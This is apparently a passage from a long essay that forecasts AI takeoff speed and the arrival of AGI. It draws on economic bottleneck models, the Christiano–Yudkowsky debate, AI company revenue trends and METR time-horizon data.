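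The share of steps AI can do is therefore a misleading guide to its effect on an occupation, according to the paper. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), whom the paper cites, also find that automation comes in jumps, but they attribute this to workers spending the time AI saves them on the steps they still do. So AI can improve gradually while its value in a particular job rises in jumps. Whether value also jumps across the whole economy depends on how many jobs have these jumps at the same time.

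### Work that growth doesn't need

AI may not have to do everything before growth takes off. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from accessory work, which can stay fixed without limiting growth. If bottleneck work doesn't expand, its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work likely includes energy, infrastructure and science, and that accessory work might include crafts, literature and fine dining.

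Restrepo assumes that computing power will grow without limit and that enough of it could do any kind of work. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and output then grows as fast as computing power. Before that point, output can depend on computing power multiplied by human labour. For example, if output is the square root of computing power times labour, doubling computing power raises output by only 41%. Afterwards, the contributions of computing power and labour are added together. If computing power contributes 90 units out of 100 and people contribute the other 10, doubling computing power raises output by 90%.

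The choice of end marker matters because growth could take off without full automation of work, which may never arrive if people always want human waiters. But one essential task that is hard to automate could delay the takeoff. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to physical work, which has often been harder to automate than reasoning. If one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. Restrepo's model has no dates, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how long any of this will take.

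### When one task can stand in for another

The delay is much shorter if tasks substitute easily for one another. A magazine can replace a photograph with an illustration, but a hospital can't replace an anaesthetist with a second surgeon. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is zero when every task is indispensable and higher when people can switch between tasks more easily. For values below one, and with the same free AI and mobile workers as before, the formula becomes

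output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This equals the earlier 1/(1 − s) when σ is zero. When σ is 0.5, it equals the square of that, so automating half the tasks raises output fourfold instead of twofold. On the ten-year path, output would then double before year 3 and reach ten times its starting level before year 7. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion depends on an elasticity below one, but the timing depends heavily on how far below one it is.

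At the far extreme, there are no bottlenecks, and AI's output adds to people's. The table compares this with the case where every task is indispensable. In the last column, AI's output starts at a thousandth of human output and triples every year, while human output stays the same.

| Year | Share of tasks automated | Output if every task is indispensable | Output if AI's work simply adds to people's |
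|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 80% | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 21 |

Both paths are smooth and look quiet for years before they surge, so total output alone is weak evidence about which kind of economy a forecaster is observing. In the last column, the early years are quiet because AI starts small, and the forecaster could have predicted the surge by tracking AI's own output.

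### Thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's inference that a slightly less capable AI would be almost as useful. He points out that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also suggests that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He thinks human intelligence has a general core that opened up many fields at once, and that an AI could gain something similar after a small change in design.

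His other comparison is with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows by itself if each leads to 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has almost no neutrons left, while the second has about 22,000 times as many as it began with. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come first, and Yudkowsky replies that "first" might mean by an hour or a month.

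In response to the chimpanzee comparison, Christiano argues that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies try to make every AI as useful as they can. A weak AI should therefore be worth much more than the comparison suggests. This seems a good reason to expect valuable products before AGI, and AI's present revenue supports that expectation. It is a weaker reason to expect the last step to AGI to be small, because companies can only sell abilities they have found a way to build.

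A more ordinary threshold is the replacement of a whole worker. If a person has to check 10% of an AI's work, one employee can oversee the work of ten. At 1%, one employee can oversee the work of 100. Once nobody has to check anything, the company can run as many copies as it can pay for. This is the bottleneck formula applied to a single job. Going from 1% to zero is a small gain in reliability, but it removes the limit set by employees' time.

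Even if AI's value jumps within each occupation, its total value can rise steadily. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable occupations, and AI crosses the threshold in one of them every month or so. Total value then rises in steps of about 1% of its final amount. If one improvement instead takes AI across the threshold in 60 occupations, most of the value arrives at once. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about which is more likely. Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow gradually in each field, while Yudkowsky thinks a single advance could cover many fields.

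Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that his main scenario had economic growth staying at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would block most of the gains from weaker AI, much as people could design a vaccine in a day but had to wait for permission to sell it. On this view, the pre-AGI period could end while AI's effect on economic output was still small.

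### Christiano's test

To tell the two pictures apart, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years.

By this test, the ten-year bottleneck path is a slow takeoff, even though it might look like a jump. Output doubles between years 2 and 6, and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until year 8. If AI went from doing none of the tasks to all of them in three years, the same formula would give a fast takeoff, because output would be only 50% higher when the first one-year doubling began.

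When AI's output adds to people's, the result depends on how quickly AI's output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI can advance gradually and still have little effect on GDP until it is almost transformative. A comment on the post, evidently by Christiano, works through the arithmetic. If AI triples its output each year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI and people produce equal amounts. AI's growth from almost nothing over the previous four years nearly doubled total output, and ordinary growth makes up the rest. Threefold annual growth is therefore roughly the fastest that passes Christiano's test. With tenfold growth, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it, so even a perfectly smooth trend can fail the test if it is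 steep enough.

In the comment, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from the 30% he gave in 2018 to 40–50%. Almost all of that 40–50% is now on worlds close to the dividing line between fast and slow takeoff, and he puts less than 10% on anything like a sudden leap. He also thinks takeoff will be much slower if people and AI produce even modestly more together than separately. One commenter replied that this effect is small enough to ignore. Whether takeoff is fast or slow may depend largely on which of them is right.

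A short timeline makes a slow takeoff hard to believe. Suppose someone expects the first one-year doubling of output to start at the end of 2030. For the takeoff to be slow, the economy would have to grow by about 19% a year from now until then. A forecaster who finds that implausible should either expect AGI later or accept that takeoff will be fast by this test.

### The argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano argued that AI's revenue was already evidence for a slow takeoff. If takeoff is slow, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, whereas a fast takeoff could start at almost any smaller figure. For the fast case, he spread the probability evenly over six tenfold steps in revenue, from $10 million a year to $10 trillion. Revenue had already passed two of those steps by reaching about $1 billion, which multiplied the odds of a slow takeoff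 by 3/2. At $100 billion the multiplier would be 3. Anthropic's revenue alone was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about three and a half steps up the scale. That multiplies the odds by roughly 2.4, which would raise a 50% estimate of a slow takeoff to about 70%.

One critic objected that believing in fast takeoff doesn't imply anything about how much AI will earn before AGI, just as conservation of energy doesn't imply anything about how quickly tritium decays. He thought language models might become as important as the internet and then stop improving, without being a step towards AGI. Christiano replied that the critic should then say where he expected revenue to stop growing. The critic is right that the even spread is arbitrary, so the factor of 2.4 is rough. But a view on which AI might earn very little before AGI has to lose some credibility as AI earns more.

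Another reply is that AI's capability is growing much faster than its value, so AI could become extremely powerful while it is still a small part of the economy. The critic who made this argument offered to bet against Christiano's prediction at odds of two to one. GDP may also fail to capture some of the progress. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy ten times cheaper, so that the same basket of goods costs 55% of what it did. If AI were a thousand times better and made that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost about 50%, only five percentage points less.

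Both sides can cite current revenue as evidence. It has risen far enough to count against the idea that only AGI will be worth much. But it is still tiny compared with the tens of trillions that Christiano's view requires, and the remaining growth has to come before AI research speeds up too much.

### Which comes first, an economic boom or automated AI research?

*Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes two orders in which events could unfold. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on longer and harder tasks across many industries, some people become extremely rich and many lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, begins only later. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world much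 like today's.

Forethought thinks the silent version gets too much attention. Current systems seem close to being able to transform parts of the economy, technology seldom makes large leaps, and people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. These are reasons to expect a substantial boom, but they don't show that it will come before automated research. Tom Davidson expects AI research to be automated before the wider economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research at once, while a hospital or a bank takes longer to adopt one. Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten, but warned that his numbers were not robust.

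The value of the period depends heavily on when automated research ends it. Suppose AI revenue is $100 billion in the first year and triples every year after that. If the period lasts three years, total revenue is $1.3 trillion. If it lasts six years, the total is $36 trillion, 28 times as much, and two-thirds of it comes in the last year. Growth would have to slow soon after that, since the next year's revenue would exceed the total now paid to workers worldwide each year.

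If a boom comes first, governments have years of visible disruption in which to pass laws, though Forethought warns that they may struggle to keep up. If automated research comes first, investors lose the most valuable years, and governments that wait for unemployment to rise may act too late. Forethought also suggests that people could influence the order by speeding up useful applications relative to AI research, which would make a silent intelligence explosion less likely.

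### What to watch for

If value is rising steadily, we should see growth in many separate occupations, with each new model adding a moderate amount to what customers were already willing to pay. One fast-growing product, such as a coding assistant, is much weaker evidence. The case for a steady rise would be stronger still if total revenue stayed on trend even when individual products took off or failed.

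If bottlenecks are holding value back, companies will report that AI does a rising share of their work while their output grows slowly. Pay should rise for the people who do the remaining essential tasks, because those tasks limit production. Falling pay for people whose work AI has taken over wouldn't be evidence of bottlenecks, since it could happen in any of the three cases.

A forecaster who sees these signs should extrapolate the share of work that AI does and then calculate output from it. On the ten-year path, output grows by about 15% a year over the first five years. If that rate continued, output at year 9 would be 3.5 times its starting level, but on this path it reaches ten times. Extrapolating the automated share gives the right answer, provided the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. If progress slowed in the way Farboodi and colleagues describe, the surge would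 come much later or not at all.

Jumps are harder to see coming, and a quiet year is poor evidence against them because Yudkowsky's view allows for many quiet years. The most useful signs would be small jumps that have already happened. For example, one model might turn several unrelated products from nearly useless to widely used within a few months, or companies in different industries might stop checking AI's work at about the same time. Another sign would be a sharp speedup in an AI company's internal research while its sales kept to their old trend. That would suggest automated research was arriving before the boom, which no one could predict from sales figures alone.

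## Extending the revenue trend

Forecasters who expect AI to earn large sums before it becomes general can try to estimate when AGI will arrive by extending AI companies' revenue trend to an amount that only general AI could plausibly earn. Reliable revenue figures are easier to find than they were a year ago because Anthropic has opened its accounts to investors. Forecasters still rely largely on judgement to choose the growth rate and the amount that would indicate AGI.

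### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). To sell them, the company had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. These are the best-checked figures available, because American rules require the full-year accounts in such a filing to be audited. Auditors usually give later quarters only a lighter review. The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of the prospectus, as Anthropic has to state on the cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

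Run rates are less reliable. Anthropic multiplies its usage charges for the latest 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). An extra $100 million of usage charges in one busy 28-day period therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. This matters because usage charges made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). Anthropic calculates the run rate from internal data that no outsider has verified (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

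OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially, so its figures come from executives or journalists' sources. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek news item, gives the company's figure for June 2025. The News' *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* repeats two figures from The Information, and Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* repeats one that unnamed people gave Bloomberg. For Anthropic, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* covers the end of 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) covers the following summer, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* covers that autumn.

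| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion | | press report |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | | company spokesperson |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | about $9 billion | press reports |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | | press report |
| March 2026 | | about $27 billion | company statement that revenue had tripled since New Year |
| May 2026 | | $47 billion | company statement |
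| July 2026 | | over $65 billion | press report |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | | press report, unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $71 billion | press report for OpenAI, company filing for Anthropic |
| October 2026 | | about $81 billion | company filing, not independently verified |

OpenAI's September figure shows how easily errors can enter a revenue series. Late that month, press reports such as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) put its run rate at almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of the third quarter. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* says investors had reached that number by adding 70% to the $40 billion reported for August, and that the true figure was about $50 billion. If the 70% growth is right, OpenAI started July at about $29 billion, which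 is hard to reconcile with more than $40 billion in August. The mistake affects the estimated growth rate more than the run rate itself. From the end of 2025 to September, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.1x a year if it reached $50 billion, but 4.9x if it reached $70 billion.

The two companies' figures also aren't fully comparable. Before the full prospectus came out, Futurum Group argued that Anthropic's headline figures were inflated because Anthropic counts some sales gross where its peers count them net. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace and Amazon keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80. Grandhi reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If we assume, for illustration, a 20% commission on all of those sales, the net figure would be about 10% lower. That difference hardly matters to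 a forecast that spans a factor of 100, provided the forecaster uses the same method for the whole series.

### The shape of the series

Measured year over year, Anthropic's revenue growth looks remarkably constant. Revenue rose 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 12.3 times its level a year earlier.

The quarterly figures look quite different. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. That implies revenue of about $0.79 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting from the filed totals gives revenue for the other missing quarters. Tenfold annual growth is equivalent to 1.8-fold quarterly growth.

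| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1x | 19x |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8x | 10x |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5x | 4.7x |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3x | 29x |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4x | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5x | 4.6x |

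The most striking change is the tripling of Anthropic's run rate, from $9 billion to $27 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The company's reported revenue of $4.73 billion for the quarter is consistent with this, since a smooth rise would have brought in about $4.1 billion. Growth was faster than Anthropic had forecast in December 2025, when it expected to reach about $26 billion at some point in 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025).

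A jump of this kind could be a step caused by one product. Futurum Group credits the rise from $9 billion to $47 billion mainly to sales to businesses and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that writes and tests software with little supervision). OpenAI's growth in the summer also came partly from its coding agent, Codex. But Claude Code had been on sale since 2025, so its launch can't explain a jump in 2026. A better explanation is that newer models made an existing product much more useful. Grandhi reports that models less than six months old generated more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which fits that explanation. But many customers routinely move to each new model and would have kept paying for the old one, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

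If coding agents had caused only a one-time jump, revenue should have levelled off afterwards, and in the third quarter it partly did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth fell from 144% to 47%. The run rates suggest an even sharper slowdown, from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion two months later, a pace of only 1.7x a year. In October, however, the run rate rose 14%, a pace of 4.9x a year.

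Several temporary causes may have contributed to the weak quarter. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and that growth would have been about 52% without them. In August, Anthropic cut off the customers who had been violating its terms of service. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's 70% rise in the same quarter suggests that some customers switched to it.

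The evidence for a lasting change of slope is therefore weak. Anthropic grew just as slowly at the end of 2025, and its two fastest quarters followed. It is also still ahead of the pace for tenfold growth in 2026, since a path from $9 billion in January to $90 billion in December would have reached only $61 billion by the end of October. thezvi quotes someone who had bet against tenfold growth this year and now gives himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning. But Anthropic warns in its filing that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly.

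A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't increase the industry's total. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $121 billion in September 2026, a pace of 6.3x a year. But when one company grows tenfold a year and another threefold, their combined growth rate rises as the faster one becomes a larger share of the total, even though neither has sped up. Any starting rate from 3x to 10x a year is defensible, but assuming that the rate will last is much bolder.

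### Larsen's argument from revenue to AGI

Thomas Larsen, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, set out a short argument early in 2026 that turns this trend into a date for AGI:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
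3. Revenue reaches $100 billion after one more tenfold year and $10 trillion after three. AGI therefore arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

Larsen chose the lower limit because he thought AGI was unlikely before the end of 2026. For the upper limit, he reasoned that $10 trillion is about a tenth of the world's output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion for 2025. If one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably be taking in half or more of today's world output, and it is hard to imagine AI earning that much without being general. He counts AGI as reached when AI research would slow down more if companies lost their AI systems than if they lost their human researchers. This definition is easier to meet than most of those that would end the pre-AGI period.

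He is more confident of the revenue range than of the growth rate, and expects the trend to slow at some point. He likes to base forecasts on revenue because it reflects what AI does in the world, whereas nobody knows which benchmark score or amount of computing power corresponds to AGI.

The table below shows the dates at different growth rates, starting from the $81 billion of October 2026. The 4.6x row uses Anthropic's pace in the third quarter, and the 3x row is close to OpenAI's recent pace.

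| Growth per year | Reaches $100 billion | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 4.6x | December 2026 | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 3x | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 2x | February 2027 | June 2030 | October 2033 |

At any of these rates, the lower limit is now weeks or months away, so it is no longer very useful for forecasting. Some readers thought from the start that it was too low, since Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion without being close to AGI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a growing retailer mostly takes sales from competitors, while AI companies are selling something new. But one AI company has reached $81 billion in revenue with models that still fall short of a good employee, which is a fair reason to raise the lower limit, perhaps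 to $1 trillion. With tenfold growth, AGI would then arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

The upper limit has a weakness too, because adding up AI companies' sales counts some money more than once, whereas GDP counts only the value each company adds. AI companies of all kinds could together report sales equal to half of world output while contributing far less than half of it.

### Is the argument circular?

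One reader compared the argument to a forecast for a puppy that has doubled in size within weeks. The forecast reasons that the puppy will outgrow a house if the trend continues, and that only a mutant could do that, so the puppy must be a mutant. If no company can earn $10 trillion without AGI, then Anthropic will earn that much only if AGI exists. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will therefore conclude that the revenue trend won't continue.

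Larsen's defenders answered that we know puppies stop growing because we have seen many grown dogs, but we have no comparable evidence for AI, which could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. Another reader suggested dropping the word AGI and claiming only that, at current growth, Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The critic accepted that version.

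The criticism applies mainly to the highest revenues the trend predicts. AI could plausibly earn several hundred billion dollars a year without being general, so growth up to that level is evidence about how fast AI is becoming useful. Above some higher level, only general AI could earn more. The chance that the trend continues past that level can't be higher than the chance that AGI arrives, and the revenue figures give the forecaster no new evidence about that chance.

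### When does growth level off?

Revenue from new products usually follows an S-curve, growing fast at first and slowing as the market fills up. Zoom doubled its revenue every quarter for a while during the Covid pandemic, and Moderna's run rate rose 2.5-fold in a single quarter from about $7 billion. Growth at both companies then slowed abruptly. Supporters of Larsen's argument replied that the pandemic had caused a surge in demand for both companies' products, while Anthropic grew faster from a larger base without such an event. This makes Anthropic's growth more impressive but gives little reason to expect it to last, because fast growth can also end when buyers have what they need or a rival catches up.

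In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the market the company has already filled:

growth rate = g × (1 − R/K)

Here R is current revenue, K is the ceiling and g is the initial growth rate, with growth compounded continuously. If g corresponds to tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's slowdown to 4.6x in the third quarter implies that R was a third of K. The ceiling would then be about $200 billion a year, which is below Larsen's upper limit.

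But the same calculation for the last quarter of 2025, when growth was almost as slow, gives a ceiling of about $25 billion, which Anthropic passed within three months. Quarterly growth is so uneven that a forecaster can't find the ceiling this way until growth has been slow for several quarters in a row.

Investors doubt that growth will stay tenfold for long. Anthropic's shares valued the company at nearly $1.8 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If a company with $10 trillion of annual revenue is worth at least one year's sales, that price implies that investors see less than about a one-in-five chance of Anthropic reaching that revenue by the end of 2028. This inference is rough, because some buyers may think that shares would be worth little in a world transformed by AI, whatever the company's revenue.

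### Whether there is enough computing power

According to an early reply to Larsen, a company can increase revenue only by using more computing power or by earning more from each unit of it. Anthropic's computing power was likely to roughly triple in a year. For revenue to grow tenfold a year, revenue per unit would then also have to more than triple every year.

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its spending on computing. According to Grandhi, the company earned 40 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose about 31-fold between those quarters. Spending on computing rose 5.9-fold and revenue per dollar spent rose 5.2-fold, so the two contributed almost equally to the growth.

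This growth will be harder to repeat. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, of which only $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers. It earned $1.82 in revenue for every dollar of computing, and about $6.80 for every dollar of computing used to serve customers. If it had used all its computing to serve customers at the same prices, revenue would have been 3.7 times as high, a little more than one tripling. But it would have had none left for training new models, and it would have needed buyers for the extra service. To earn more per dollar of computing after that, it would have to raise prices or make its models cheaper to run. Running costs are quite likely to fall, but competition tends to force companies to pass the savings on to customers, and Anthropic is already cutting prices.

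Anthropic's contracts allow a rough revenue forecast based on the computing it has agreed to buy. EconoTimes puts the commitments that fall due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar committed, that would bring in about $147 billion, a little over twice the third quarter's annualized revenue. Anthropic can sign more contracts, and thezvi expects it to need them. But growth close to tenfold would require several times the computing it has committed to buy for that year, or several times the revenue per dollar of computing.

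Tenfold annual growth at Anthropic would also have odd consequences for its rivals. Readers of Larsen's argument noted that Anthropic would be earning $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion a year later. OpenAI, by one projection, would be earning $250 billion and then $800 billion. If the two had similar amounts of computing power, OpenAI would make more money by renting its chips to Anthropic than by using them. A simpler conclusion is that Anthropic's growth rate will move towards the industry's.

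### A large market without general AI

Larsen's upper limit assumes any AI that earns one company $10 trillion must be general. Several readers doubted this. People already pay enormous sums for engineering, medical advice and legal work, and an AI could excel at those while remaining poor at physical work, comedy or designing better AI. One reader thought a model only slightly better than today's could earn $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy.

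A defender of the argument conceded the point over ten years but not over three. Reaching $10 trillion by 2029 with AI like today's would require companies to build thousands of specialised products and reorganise whole industries very quickly. An AI that could simply take over a professional's job would reach that figure much faster.

This seems right, and it means that the same revenue is better evidence of AGI if it comes quickly than if it comes slowly. At 10x a year, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion at the end of 2028, and general AI would be the most natural explanation. At 2x, it would get there in 2033, and seven more years of ordinary adoption could explain much of the revenue. So a forecaster who lowers the growth rate has to move AGI to the later date in the table and also lower the probability that AGI comes with that revenue.

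### Revenue as an anchor in the AI Futures model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue to its own forecasting model, in a more careful form. Where Larsen extends revenue over time, the model ties it to capability. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, or alternatively effective compute, and fits an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's run-rate revenue. Revenue has so far risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so the relationship is

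revenue = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

where R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and index score and E is a future score. The forecaster then guesses how much the leading company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, the AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers. The curve converts that revenue into a capability level, and the rest of the model estimates when AI will reach it.

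For example, suppose the leading developer earns $65 billion a year with a model that scores 161, and the Automated Coder arrives when revenue reaches $1 trillion a year. Revenue has to grow 15-fold, which takes about 18 more points, or 1.2 years at 15 points a year. If data centre construction slows and progress falls to 10 points a year, it takes 1.8 years. A line fitted to past revenue would miss this delay. This method can also give an earlier date if AI starts to speed up AI research.

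The group doesn't expect revenue to keep its past relationship with capability. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and how much computing power it devotes to customers, and the curve leaves out both. To allow for this, the group set current growth at 5x to 7x a year instead of 10x. In the example, growth of 6x a year would lengthen the wait from 1.2 years to 1.5.

Revenue is one of three anchors in the model, along with METR's time horizon and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The group puts the most weight on the speed-up, partly because it is easier to say how much the Automated Coder would speed up programmers than how much revenue it would bring in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge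 that they may have been biased towards their existing views. The revenue anchor also gives a date for the automation of coding, so a forecast of AGI has to add the time between that and AGI.

### A worked example with remote work

Another way to choose the target is to start from what people now earn for work that AI might do. Suppose remote work is worth $20 trillion a year worldwide and AI companies collect 10% of the value of the work they automate. They would then earn $2 trillion a year once AI does all remote work.

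Take their combined run rate as $100 billion in July 2026. Anthropic was at $65 billion by the end of that month, and OpenAI was somewhere between $29 billion and $40 billion. Revenue therefore has to grow by a factor of 20. The time this takes is

years = log(W × c / R₀) / log(growth per year)

where W is the value of remote work, c is the share that AI companies capture and R₀ is the starting revenue. With W at $20 trillion, the dates are:

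| Share captured | Revenue needed | At 10x a year | At 3x a year | At 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.4 trillion | February 2027 | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| 5% | $1 trillion | July 2027 | August 2028 | November 2029 |
| 10% | $2 trillion | November 2027 | April 2029 | November 2030 |
| 20% | $4 trillion | February 2028 | November 2029 | November 2031 |
| 50% | $10 trillion | July 2028 | September 2030 | March 2033 |

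Doubling the share delays the date by under four months if revenue grows 10x a year, by nearly eight months at 3x and by a year at 2x. Doubling the estimate of what remote work is worth has the same effect. The growth rate matters more, since with a 10% share, growth of 2x a year instead of 10x delays the date by three years. Revenue in the first few months fits the slower growth rates better. The two companies' combined run rate was about $121 billion in September, which is between the 2x and 3x paths. On the 10x path, it would have been about $160 billion.

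AI companies would reach the target sooner if they captured a smaller share of the value of the work they automate. If they charge very little, they can automate all remote work while earning only $400 billion, so modest revenue would indicate a lot of automation. A low share is plausible, since the vendor in the law-firm example collected $1,000 a month for work worth about $43,000, or roughly 2%. But the competition that keeps the share low also slows revenue growth, so a forecaster who assumes a 2% share should hesitate to pair it with 10x growth.

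The calculation doesn't show how general AI systems will be when revenue reaches the target. Revenue from automating remote work is the value of all remote work, multiplied by the fraction that AI does and the share of that value that AI companies capture. AI companies would earn $2 trillion if AI did all remote work and they captured 10% of its value, or if AI did a fifth of the work and they captured half the value of that fifth. If they also earned revenue from advertising, or from services that people weren't previously paid to provide, they could reach $2 trillion with even less remote work automated.

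A forecaster could narrow this down by looking at which occupations the money comes from. Suppose programming makes up a tenth of remote work, or $2 trillion a year, and AI companies automate all of it and collect half the value. They would earn $1 trillion. On the 5% row, that much revenue implies that AI does all remote work, but humans would still be doing 90% of it. The same $1 trillion spread across accounting, law, design and customer service would be much better evidence of general ability.

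Revenue can also give no sign that AGI is close. In the first half of 2026, almost three-quarters of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, much of it to research. If the company found that its models were more valuable as researchers than as products, it could move even more computing away from customers. Its sales might then slow just as AGI drew close.

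## Extending capability trends to a date

Forecasters also extrapolate measures of capability itself, most often METR's time horizon. The hardest part is deciding how long a time horizon AI would need to count as general, or even to replace programmers.

### From tasks to a horizon

METR's series starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph. No single test is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for current models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and ranked the tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The 66 easiest are single steps in a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds. The HCAST set contains longer software tasks, and RE-Bench consists of research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

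In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

The first three rows of the table are METR's January figures, and the last is its May 2026 reading. The other rows are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays METR's data file as of October 2026.

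| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
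| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
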